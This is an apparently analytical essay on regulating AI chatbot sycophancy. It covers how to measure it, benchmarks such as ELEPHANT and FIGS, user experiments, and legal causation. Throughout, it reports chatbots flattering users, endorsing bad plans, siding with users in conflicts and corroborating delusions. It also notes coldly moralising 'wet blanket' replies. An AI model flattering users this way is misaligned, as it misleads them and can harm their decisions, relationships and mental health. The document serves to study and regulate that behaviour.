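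A New Mexico jury applied a different standard on 24 March 2026, when it found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had accused Meta of deceptive and unconscionable practices that left children exposed to sexual exploitation, and jurors heard from senior executives and saw internal company documents. MLex reports that the jury counted 37,500 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, then reached a similar conclusion on whether Meta had willfully committed an unconscionable trade practice, which doubled the penalty to $375 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the verdict as finding that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about exploitation. Internal documents are close to essential for proving concealment, because a jury has to compare what the company knew with what it told the public.

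Neither jury had to find that Meta wanted to harm children, and a chatbot plaintiff with similar claims wouldn't have to produce a memo recommending flattery. But jurors in the Los Angeles case received repeated instructions not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers could attack autoplay without discussing any video, whereas a plaintiff alleging sycophancy would have to show the jury what the chatbot wrote. Plaintiffs may be able to argue that Section 230 doesn't protect those words because they come from the company's own model, not another user, but they would still have to answer the claim that the First Amendment does.

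## Judging a chatbot by its observed effect

Sycophancy can have an effect at three levels: the chatbot's answer changes, the user's beliefs or conduct change, or someone is harmed. Suppose three people ask a chatbot about their plans to open a café. It would normally advise against all three plans, but it tells these people their plans are good because they seem hopeful. The first ignores the advice. The second quits her job, opens the café and does well. The third also quits his job and opens a café, but he loses his savings. The chatbot has broken a rule against sycophantic answers in all three cases, a rule against changing users' conduct through sycophancy in two, and a rule against causing harm through sycophancy in one.

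Legislators have chosen different levels of effect to regulate. New York's clause on flattery applies to a chatbot's answers to minors. The EU's AI Act requires both a distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm, and California lets a child sue only after suffering actual harm.

Each level takes more evidence to prove than the one before. Anyone can check whether an answer changes by asking the question again. Showing that the answer changed what somebody did requires knowing what they would have done otherwise, which usually takes an experiment with human participants. An injury may have several causes, and it may fall on someone other than the user. In the lawsuit over Graciela Dela Torre's court filings, the plaintiff is the insurer that had to respond to them, so a study of ChatGPT's users would miss the insurer's costs.

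### Measuring preference sensitivity

At the level of answers, the quantity to measure is

preference sensitivity = P(model endorses the claim, given that the user hints at wanting it) − P(model endorses the claim, given that the user hints at nothing),

with the facts held fixed. Stanford Law School's commentary on the Dela Torre case describes how to run the test. The investigator gives the chatbot the same letter and the same neutral task twice, and in one version the user hints that she hopes the letter is wrong. The investigator then compares the conclusions, the confidence, the treatment of unfavourable law and the recommended action. Next she changes a fact that should matter, such as whether Dela Torre signed the release, and checks that the answer moves. Without this last step, a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would pass. The commentary also treats reflexive disagreement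 as a defect, so a large negative score is a failure too.

In an invented example, an investigator collects 400 business plans and asks a chatbot twice whether each is financially sound. The second time, the investigator adds, "I've dreamed about this for years and I really hope you'll say yes."

| | Yes without the hint | No without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Yes with the hint | 220 | 68 |
| No with the hint | 20 | 92 |

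The chatbot approves 288 plans with the hint (72%) and 240 without it (60%), so its preference sensitivity is 12 percentage points. Because each plan appears in both conditions, the standard error depends on the 88 plans for which the answer changed:

√(68 + 20 − (68 − 20)²/400) / 400 = 0.023.

The 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 4.4 points, or roughly 8 to 16. The 20 changes in the wrong direction are probably random, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

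Now suppose a second chatbot approves 80% of the plans with the hint and 79% without it. If its answer changed on 36 plans, the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 points. The investigator has no evidence that this chatbot is telling people what they want to hear, because it approves nearly as many plans when nobody seems to want approval. Judging the chatbots only by how often they agree with hopeful users would still rank the second as worse than the first, at 80% against 72%. Its higher rate may mean that it is a poor judge of businesses, or that most of the plans are good.

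The investigator should also ask each question many times. A model that gives way a fifth of the time will usually hold firm, so testing only its most likely answer would reveal no sycophancy. For this reason, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, took 20 answers to every prompt.

Holding the facts fixed is hard because a hint can contain evidence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user writes that everyone at a meeting disliked her idea and that she "could tell". In the neutral version, people were merely quiet. The user was in the room, so her impression is some evidence of what her colleagues thought, and a model might reasonably give it weight. Li and colleagues warn that paired prompts like these don't establish sycophancy by themselves.

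The choice of hint also matters. *SyPS* (2026) presents each situation in eight versions, including one that is neutral, one where the user sounds confident and one where the user applies emotional pressure. *SWAY* (2026) compares how often a model takes a position when the user leans towards it and when the user leans away. This comparison can detect a model that tells pessimists what they expect to hear, but it leaves out the neutral answer, so it can't show which user received the distorted answer.

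Like the poetry test by Sharma and colleagues, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts giving way as sycophancy only if the model had first answered correctly. Models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages where they were more accurate. Each correlation is based on only six languages, so the pattern is tentative, but it doesn't support the idea that sycophancy will disappear as models learn more.

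### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. The best-known one for social sycophancy comes from Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*. They build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants others to accept, and define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. It has four forms:

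- validation, where the model affirms the user's feelings or perspective;
- indirectness, where it hedges instead of giving clear guidance;
- framing, where it accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them;
- moral sycophancy, where it takes the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is.

For the first three, GPT-4o labels each reply 1 if it shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

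S = the average over all prompts of (the model's label − the label of a human reply to the same prompt).

A score of zero means that the model affirms people as often as human advisers do. Across 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for humans. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had decided that they did. Averaged over the three traits, the models protected the poster's self-image 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did.

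The test of moral sycophancy comes closest to measuring preference sensitivity. It uses 1,591 posts in which the community had sided with the poster, each rewritten by GPT-4o from the other person's point of view. A model fails if it tells both people that they aren't in the wrong. Models failed in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 failed in 22%.

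However, a lenient judge might clear both people, whichever of them was asking. When the researchers retold the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer part of the conflict, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and a large Llama model's rose from 67% to 68%. If the models had been reacting mainly to the user's stake, the rates should have fallen further. This isn't conclusive, because a retold story may still favour the person who first told it, but leniency probably explains some of the 48%.

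All 11 of those models are now out of date. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight that were current in September. Another language model plays a user who exchanges five messages with the chatbot, adapts to its replies and presses for the answer the user wants. In one scenario, a team lead whose colleague missed a deadline suspects sabotage and wants help with a complaint. The chatbot fails on sycophancy if it starts calling the delay deliberate because she insists, but it should revise its answer if she produces a message in which the colleague admits to delaying on purpose. A separate support score measures whether the chatbot acknowledges the feelings she has described and leaves her decisions to her.

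The table shows, for five of the models, the share of 390 scenarios in which each was sycophantic. The middle column shows results with an ordinary system prompt, and the last column shows results with a prompt that asks for both accuracy and warmth.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
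| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | Not tested |

About a third of the failures under the ordinary prompt were severe. Of all the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a one-reply test would miss most of them. These percentages are not estimates of how often the models flatter people in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and kept the harder one, and the simulated user is unusually persistent. There is also no neutral version of each conversation to use as a baseline, so the scores depend on an AI judge's view of which concessions the evidence justified. That judge agreed with human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other.

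A third prompt, which told the models to put accuracy first, reduced sycophancy further, to 7.4% for Gemini and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But the models also became colder. Gemini failed on support in 41.8% of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 12.8%, up from 1.8%. A regulator that looked only at sycophancy would have recorded a large improvement. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate under the ordinary prompt and also the highest failure rate on support, at 26.4%.

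### How far the benchmarks agree

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers apply the word "sycophancy" to different behaviours. Benchmarks therefore rank models differently. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic models and Gemini was the least sycophantic. The order was reversed in SycEval, an earlier benchmark that challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. Even within one benchmark, scores may be only weakly related. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the four subtests of Syco-bench correlate at less than 0.3. A rule that forbids "sycophancy" without specifying which kind would let a developer choose the benchmark on which its model does best.

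Benchmark results can also differ for the same answers, depending on the grader. Pulipaka and colleagues reran part of SycEval with one model and 400 questions, then had two AI models grade the same answers using the same instructions. GPT-4o flagged 93 cases of sycophancy and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, but only 29 cases were flagged by both. SycEval grades answers against a reference, which should have made it easy for the graders to agree.

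Gupta and colleagues found another problem in the wording of SycEval's prompts. SycEval's designers had concluded that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. But at the two weakest levels of pressure, only the early objection included the user's preferred answer, and naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 points more often. When both objections named an answer, models gave way less often to the early one in three of five tests. Moving an instruction about the format of the reply made one model give way 19 points more often and another 8 points less, on the same 36 questions. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. Still, a developer facing a penalty over a 12-point difference would have good reason to question whether the wording of the prompts caused it.

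FIGS and ELEPHANT differ mainly in how they treat warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its framing scorer did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but it flagged most sound replies when the researchers varied the style of the replies. The FIGS judge told the two replies apart in 48 pairs. It had an advantage, since the same team wrote the replies and built the judge, and the comparison left out ELEPHANT's test of moral sycophancy. Still, the result shows that ELEPHANT's validation score shouldn't decide whether a particular reply breaks the law.

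An effect rule also has to specify which version of a chatbot it covers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) sent the same 1,000 Reddit posts through each model's consumer interface and through its API, which other companies use to build products on the model. Social sycophancy differed between the two. Most researchers test the API because it is easier to automate, but most people use the consumer interface.

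### The argument for an effect test

The argument for judging chatbots by their effects has three premises: the harm is the same whatever the developer's motive, outsiders can't easily see motives, and the developer is in the best position to measure effects.

The man who lost his savings on a café lost the same amount whether the developer wanted to flatter him or had trained on user ratings without considering what they would reward. His loss is a good reason to help him and to change the model, but a weaker reason to make the developer pay, because a company could run every sensible test and still release a model that flatters people in a way nobody had thought to check. Strict product liability already makes manufacturers pay for some accidents of this kind, partly because they can insure against them and spread the cost across their customers. But nobody has settled how much preference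 sensitivity makes a chatbot defective. The limit can't realistically be zero, since every model in FIGS failed some scenarios.

The objection about accidents is weaker when the remedy is an order to fix the model. In FIGS, a prompt that asked for accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models tested with it, without making them colder. A developer could try that prompt in an afternoon, though it may work less well elsewhere because the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules.

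The second premise is true but incomplete. An investigator can send a chatbot 800 prompts with just an account, whereas reading its developer's messages takes a court order. However, judging by effect may replace disputes about motives with disputes about baselines. When Cheng and colleagues gave models 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models accepted 86% of them. The researchers had no human replies for comparison, so they assumed that a good adviser would accept half, which gives a score of 36 points. If a good adviser would accept none, the score is 86. They leave the choice of baseline "to the reader's discretion".

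Human replies aren't a neutral baseline either. People who post on a forum about bad behaviour expect bluntness, and a friend or therapist would probably validate them more often than the forum's commenters do. Measuring preference sensitivity avoids this problem by comparing the model with itself. Even when a test needs a baseline, disputes about it are easier to examine than disputes about motive, because each side can rerun the test with the baseline it prefers and publish both results.

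Developers have the best access to their own models, and some already publish measurements. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (discouraging, dismissive or moralising). A developer can count how often its model agrees with people, but it can't learn from that count how much agreement its users should get, and some users want a lot. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people disliked obsequious chatbots and liked excited ones, and their reactions to uncritical agreement were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

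Some of these wishes don't conflict with accuracy. If a student preparing for a debate asks for arguments on one side, she has changed the task, and the chatbot should give her a one-sided answer. A chatbot can also sound excited about a risky plan without changing its estimate of the risk. But an adult who asks the chatbot to say that a bad plan is good is asking for an inaccurate answer. An effect rule must either forbid that answer, which is paternalistic, or allow it, in which case a developer could offer flattery as a setting that users switch on.

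### Hard cases

A raw agreement rate counts against a chatbot that agrees with a user who is right, and so do measures that treat every change of position as a failure. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate of about 58% includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which according to *PARROT* were most of the changes it counted. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the scoring from another benchmark, SYCON, to 55 conversations in which the user produced valid new evidence. It recorded a change of position in 25 of them, and the FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those.

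Preference sensitivity usually handles this case well, because a chatbot that already gives the correct answer without a hint doesn't need to change it to agree with the user. But if the chatbot answers the neutral question wrongly and switches to the right answer because the user hints at it, its score rises even though its answer has improved. A rule based on harm would ignore this change, but a rule based on answers might reasonably count it, since a chatbot that follows a correct hint without new evidence may also follow an incorrect one. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests for this directly by checking whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

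A grieving user needs comfort, which a chatbot can usually give without endorsing anything false. In one ELEPHANT prompt, the user's fiancée's father had died suddenly, and the user then found a strongly affectionate email exchange. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed a model to reply coldly, and it wrote, "this is not your secret to bury or your investigation to conduct". ELEPHANT's validation scorer and the FIGS sycophancy score both passed this reply, and only the support score flagged it as a failure. A developer required only to minimise sycophancy could comply by making its chatbot unkind.

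Warmth may still carry some risk. In November 2025, xAI promoted Grok 4.1 with a tender reply to someone who missed their cat, and the model scored highest on a test of emotional intelligence. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that its sycophancy rate had risen from 0.07 to 0.19 in one of its modes. One release can't show that the empathy caused the increase, and the FIGS results suggest that developers can make a chatbot empathetic without making it more sycophantic. Comfort and accuracy do conflict when a widow asks whether her husband suffered and the medical notes suggest that he did. If the chatbot says no because she hopes he didn't, it breaks a rule against changing answers to please the user, even though the answer may do her no harm and the truth might hurt her.

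A blunt correct answer raises the opposite problem. Suppose a chatbot tells a writer that her novel isn't ready for publication, and she is miserable for a month. The chatbot would have said the same to anyone, so its preference sensitivity is zero. Under a rule based only on distress, the answer would still count against the chatbot, and developers would have a reason to make their chatbots flatter people. To avoid this, a rule based on injury has to require that the harm came from the shift in the answer, which means testing preference sensitivity first.

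A reaction that affects one user in a million could have affected 500 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. A test of ordinary size would not detect it. If an investigator runs 400 conversations and nothing goes wrong, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.75%. Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority, as they did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. If 2% of users shift by 50 points and the rest don't shift at all, the average preference sensitivity is 1 point, the same as for the second chatbot in the worked example. A developer should therefore test vulnerable users separately.

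No one could foresee some other reactions. A man might ask when the last train leaves, receive the correct time and take it as a sign that he must abandon his family. A rule about answers would clear the chatbot, but a rule about injury would do so only if it also required the harm to be foreseeable. California's law has a similar test, based on how "a reasonable child" would be affected. But to apply a foreseeability requirement, a court has to decide what the developer ought to have known, and it will want to see the developer's records.

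## What experiments on users show and what they could prove

Researchers test whether sycophantic answers change what people believe or do by randomly assigning participants to different chatbots or replies and comparing the groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only in what they read.

Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and published the final results in *Science* in March 2026. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that this person was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right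 they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
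| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. A one-point rise in feeling right is still large for one conversation, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, so it may not have lasted. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

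A warm, human-like tone made no difference to either rating. The endorsement seems to have caused the harm, so a developer could remove it and keep the warmth. Telling readers that an AI wrote the reply didn't protect them, although they trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written. All twelve state laws on companion chatbots require that disclosure. It may serve other purposes, but on this evidence it won't do much to protect users from sycophancy.

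The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group for comparison. They left it out because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Their figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic with neutral replies about conflicts in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who received sycophantic replies blamed the other person no more than those who received neutral ones, and considered that person's perspective no less. Cheng and colleagues measured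 different outcomes, such as feeling right and wanting to apologise, but this result is still a reason not to attribute their larger figures to flattery alone.

### Beliefs and decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The one-sided choice of facts changed people's attitudes, and the validation made the conversations enjoyable. People also thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, so users are poor judges of whether a chatbot has flattered them.

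The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest money, or what a company would earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

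The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's leaning than one against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, probably because even a biased chatbot mentioned things the user hadn't considered. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this benefit largely disappeared, and choices ended up about as far apart as without any chatbot.

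Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% wrongly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further towards their initial leanings. A regulator shouldn't presume harm to users just because a model's answers are sycophantic.

The experiment makes two comparisons, and a court could need either. The first, between an ordinary chatbot and none, is relevant to whether chatbots should be allowed at all, and on these tasks the chatbot helped. The second, between two chatbots that differ in sycophancy, is relevant to whether sycophancy is a defect, and the more sycophantic one did worse. A chatbot can be better than none and still be defective. However, Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so they can't say how much users would gain from it. Most of their tasks also didn't involve a user's pride the way a quarrel with a sister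 does.

Confirmation can matter more when people have to discover something for themselves. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied 557 people using a puzzle in which the player guesses a hidden rule. People often test only examples that fit their guess, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI may strengthen this habit. An adviser who supplies more confirming examples can make someone more confident without saying anything false.

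### What happens over weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest randomised trial that varied sycophancy itself. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group only answered surveys. The researchers made the neutral version by using a second language model call to remove validating language from each reply. The conversations covered personal matters in which participants might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

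The next table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. When d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group.

| Outcome | d | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | 0.19 | Yes |
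| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

Average social satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference could add up across hundreds of millions of users, but it would be hard to call it an injury to any one of them. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and three of their four primary outcomes showed no effect. Participants didn't see their friends less. The trial supports the claim that sycophancy changes how people regard their relationships, but not the claim that it has begun to replace them.

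Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and were in a better mood after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not for practical information. Feeling understood is a benefit in itself, so any account of users' welfare has to include it.

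In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to create five versions with different levels of warmth. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while the least warm was cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday. The researchers didn't vary how often the model agreed with people, so their results apply more directly to companionship than to sycophancy.

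Friendly versions improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold versions did, but the advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection), and the 95% confidence intervals exclude any effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

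These trials depend on people acting on what chatbots tell them, and many do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had asked about health, careers or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of a control group who had talked about hobbies. The control group's figure suggests that the question picked up much minor advice. Still, more than 60% of people reported following advice that an AI grader had classed as high-stakes. Their well-being afterwards was no better than that of the control group.

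#### Why three weeks can't stand for a year

Kirk and colleagues show why nobody should assume that a trend will continue. Over the month, people found the friendly versions less engaging but felt more sadness when conversations ended. An effect of sycophancy might likewise fade as users tire of praise, or grow as they come to rely on it.

Ibrahim and colleagues paid people to complete four sessions a week, so their trial couldn't detect compulsive late-night use. They also cleared the chat history after each conversation, whereas many commercial chatbots remember their users. About 16% of the people assigned to a chatbot didn't complete every session. The dropout rate was similar in all groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely. However, the people most absorbed in a private relationship with a chatbot may never volunteer for research.

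Surveys can follow people for longer, but they give weaker evidence about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with other humans. But loneliness may have led people to the app. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 743 people who didn't return, which helps only if their model of who drops out is right. They measured companionship, so even a causal effect wouldn't show that sycophancy was responsible.

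Even short studies need control groups. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from chatbots that did or didn't know personal details about them. People's views of the chatbots' competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to them, changed mainly through repeated use, not personalisation. If the researchers had studied only the personalised chatbots, they might have attributed these changes to personalisation. Researchers who follow only users of a sycophantic chatbot could likewise mistake the effects of repeated use for effects of sycophancy.

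### Satisfaction is not welfare

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to their source. The same replies left them less willing to repair a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

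A developer watching ratings and return visits would have counted these results as successes. The developer can't detect the harm from those figures, because the flattery that causes the harm also raises them.

Kirk and colleagues measured how much people liked a chatbot separately from how much they wanted more of it. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet people who had used the friendly versions were about 6 points more interested in having AI companions in future. A company that relied on first-day ratings would overestimate how much users would enjoy the product a month later, and one that relied on return visits might mistake growing attachment for growing satisfaction.

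Users don't always want more flattery, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately friendly versions were more popular than the friendliest. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that many people found ChatGPT's flattery irritating rather than harmful, and that concerns about addiction made up about 1.4% of the discussion it analysed. Competition may therefore discourage the kind of gushing that followed the GPT-4o update. But it gives developers no reason to go below the level of flattery that users prefer, and that level may not be the best one for users.

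To identify harm, a regulator has to measure the outcomes it cares about, such as whether people answered a question correctly, made up with a relative or lost money, and it has to do so some time after the conversation. Popularity isn't evidence of harm, and treating every rise in retention as a sign of it would penalise good products. Some of these outcomes need a value judgement. Ending a friendship may be a mistake or a relief, so researchers who count every reconciliation as an improvement are already making that judgement.

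### General and specific causation

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, a plaintiff usually has to prove both general causation, meaning that the exposure can cause a certain kind of harm in people, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this person's harm. A regulator that wants to change a product before anyone sues may need to show only general causation, and Section 5 of the FTC Act covers practices that are merely likely to cause substantial injury.

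The evidence of general causation is good for some modest harms. Randomised experiments show that sycophantic replies can make people surer that they are right in a quarrel or in politics. There is some evidence from one trial that weeks of such replies reduce satisfaction with other people. No experiment shows that sycophancy causes psychosis, suicide or financial ruin, and none is likely to, because no ethics board would let researchers test whether affirming people's delusions makes them ill.

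Researchers have to study the severe harms indirectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Simulated users who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy became certain of something false much less often than trusting ones, but generally still more often than when the chatbot made errors without favouring their views. The simulation shows that even rational users can spiral into false certainty, but it can't show how often this happens to real people, who can also ask a friend or close the app.

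*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations. Logs like these can show what the chatbot wrote and when the user's beliefs changed, but not how the same person would have fared with a more candid chatbot. Logs chosen because something went wrong also can't show how often things go wrong.

#### One patient, several causes

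In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department in a manic state. A chatbot appeared to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had triggered the episode. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) report on a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After his diagnosis, while receiving treatment, he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In both cases the illness had another cause or an earlier start, though the chatbot may have made it worse or harder to treat.

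The distinction affects what a court could award. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes four roles a chatbot may have. A catalyst brings on symptoms in a previously healthy person, and an amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. A co-author helps develop a harmful story over many exchanges. In the fourth role, the chatbot is only the object of the delusion and may have done nothing wrong, since people have long had delusions about radios and televisions.

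A chatbot that only worsens an existing illness can still be a legal cause of harm. Under a long-standing rule of tort law, a defendant can't escape liability because the victim was unusually fragile, although it may owe compensation only for the worsening. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with sycophancy and factual errors to produce delusions. They call this mechanism provisional. If they are right, it is often a mistake to ask whether the illness or the chatbot was responsible, because neither would have caused the delusions alone.

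#### When is it more likely than not?

In most civil cases a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Group statistics can help. Suppose a harm occurs at a rate p₀ without an exposure and p₁ with it, and the exposure never protects anyone. Then the chance that it made the difference for an exposed person who suffered the harm is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The probability that an exposure caused a particular person's harm exceeds 50% only if the exposure more than doubles the rate of that harm. In 1995 a US federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and required evidence that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts treat evidence of doubling as useful but not essential.

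In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 50% of people in the sycophantic condition wrote letters that didn't apologise or admit fault, compared with 25% in the other condition. For someone who read flattering replies and didn't apologise, the chance that the flattery made the difference is therefore (50 − 25)/50, or one half, which is exactly at the boundary of "more likely than not". Failing to apologise is also not an injury for which anyone can claim damages.

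The figures for dependence are lower. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that is a warning sign of dependence but doesn't establish it. They estimated that friendly versions produced one additional case for every 23 people compared with cold versions. Their results imply rates of about 25% with friendly versions and 21% with cold ones, so friendliness accounted for roughly one in six cases among people who used the friendly versions. When they compared friendly, emotional conversations with cold, political ones, they estimated one additional case for every 11 people, which raises the share to about a third. A plaintiff with only these statistics would lose, even though the effect on a large population could be considerable.

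Evidence about a particular person can make the case stronger or weaker than the average effect would. A lawyer would want to know whether the person had symptoms before using the chatbot, whether the symptoms got worse after particular answers, and whether there were other causes. Testing the chatbot's preference sensitivity on the same conversation could show that it was sycophantic, but not what the user would have done after a candid answer.

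Graciela Dela Torre had already asked her lawyer to reopen her settlement, so ChatGPT can't have given her the idea. Her decision to fire her lawyers is easier to attribute to ChatGPT's answer. To prove that sycophancy caused that decision, someone would have to show that ChatGPT would have answered a neutral question differently and that she would then have kept her lawyers. Luettgau and colleagues found that most people follow AI advice, which makes the second claim plausible but can't prove what she would have done.

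### What a company's own trials could add

Developers' A/B tests are randomised trials larger than any university could run. If OpenAI released the results of its tests of the April 2025 update, researchers could compare people who got the update with people who didn't. Both groups were using the actual product in their ordinary lives, and nobody was paying them or telling them when to use it.

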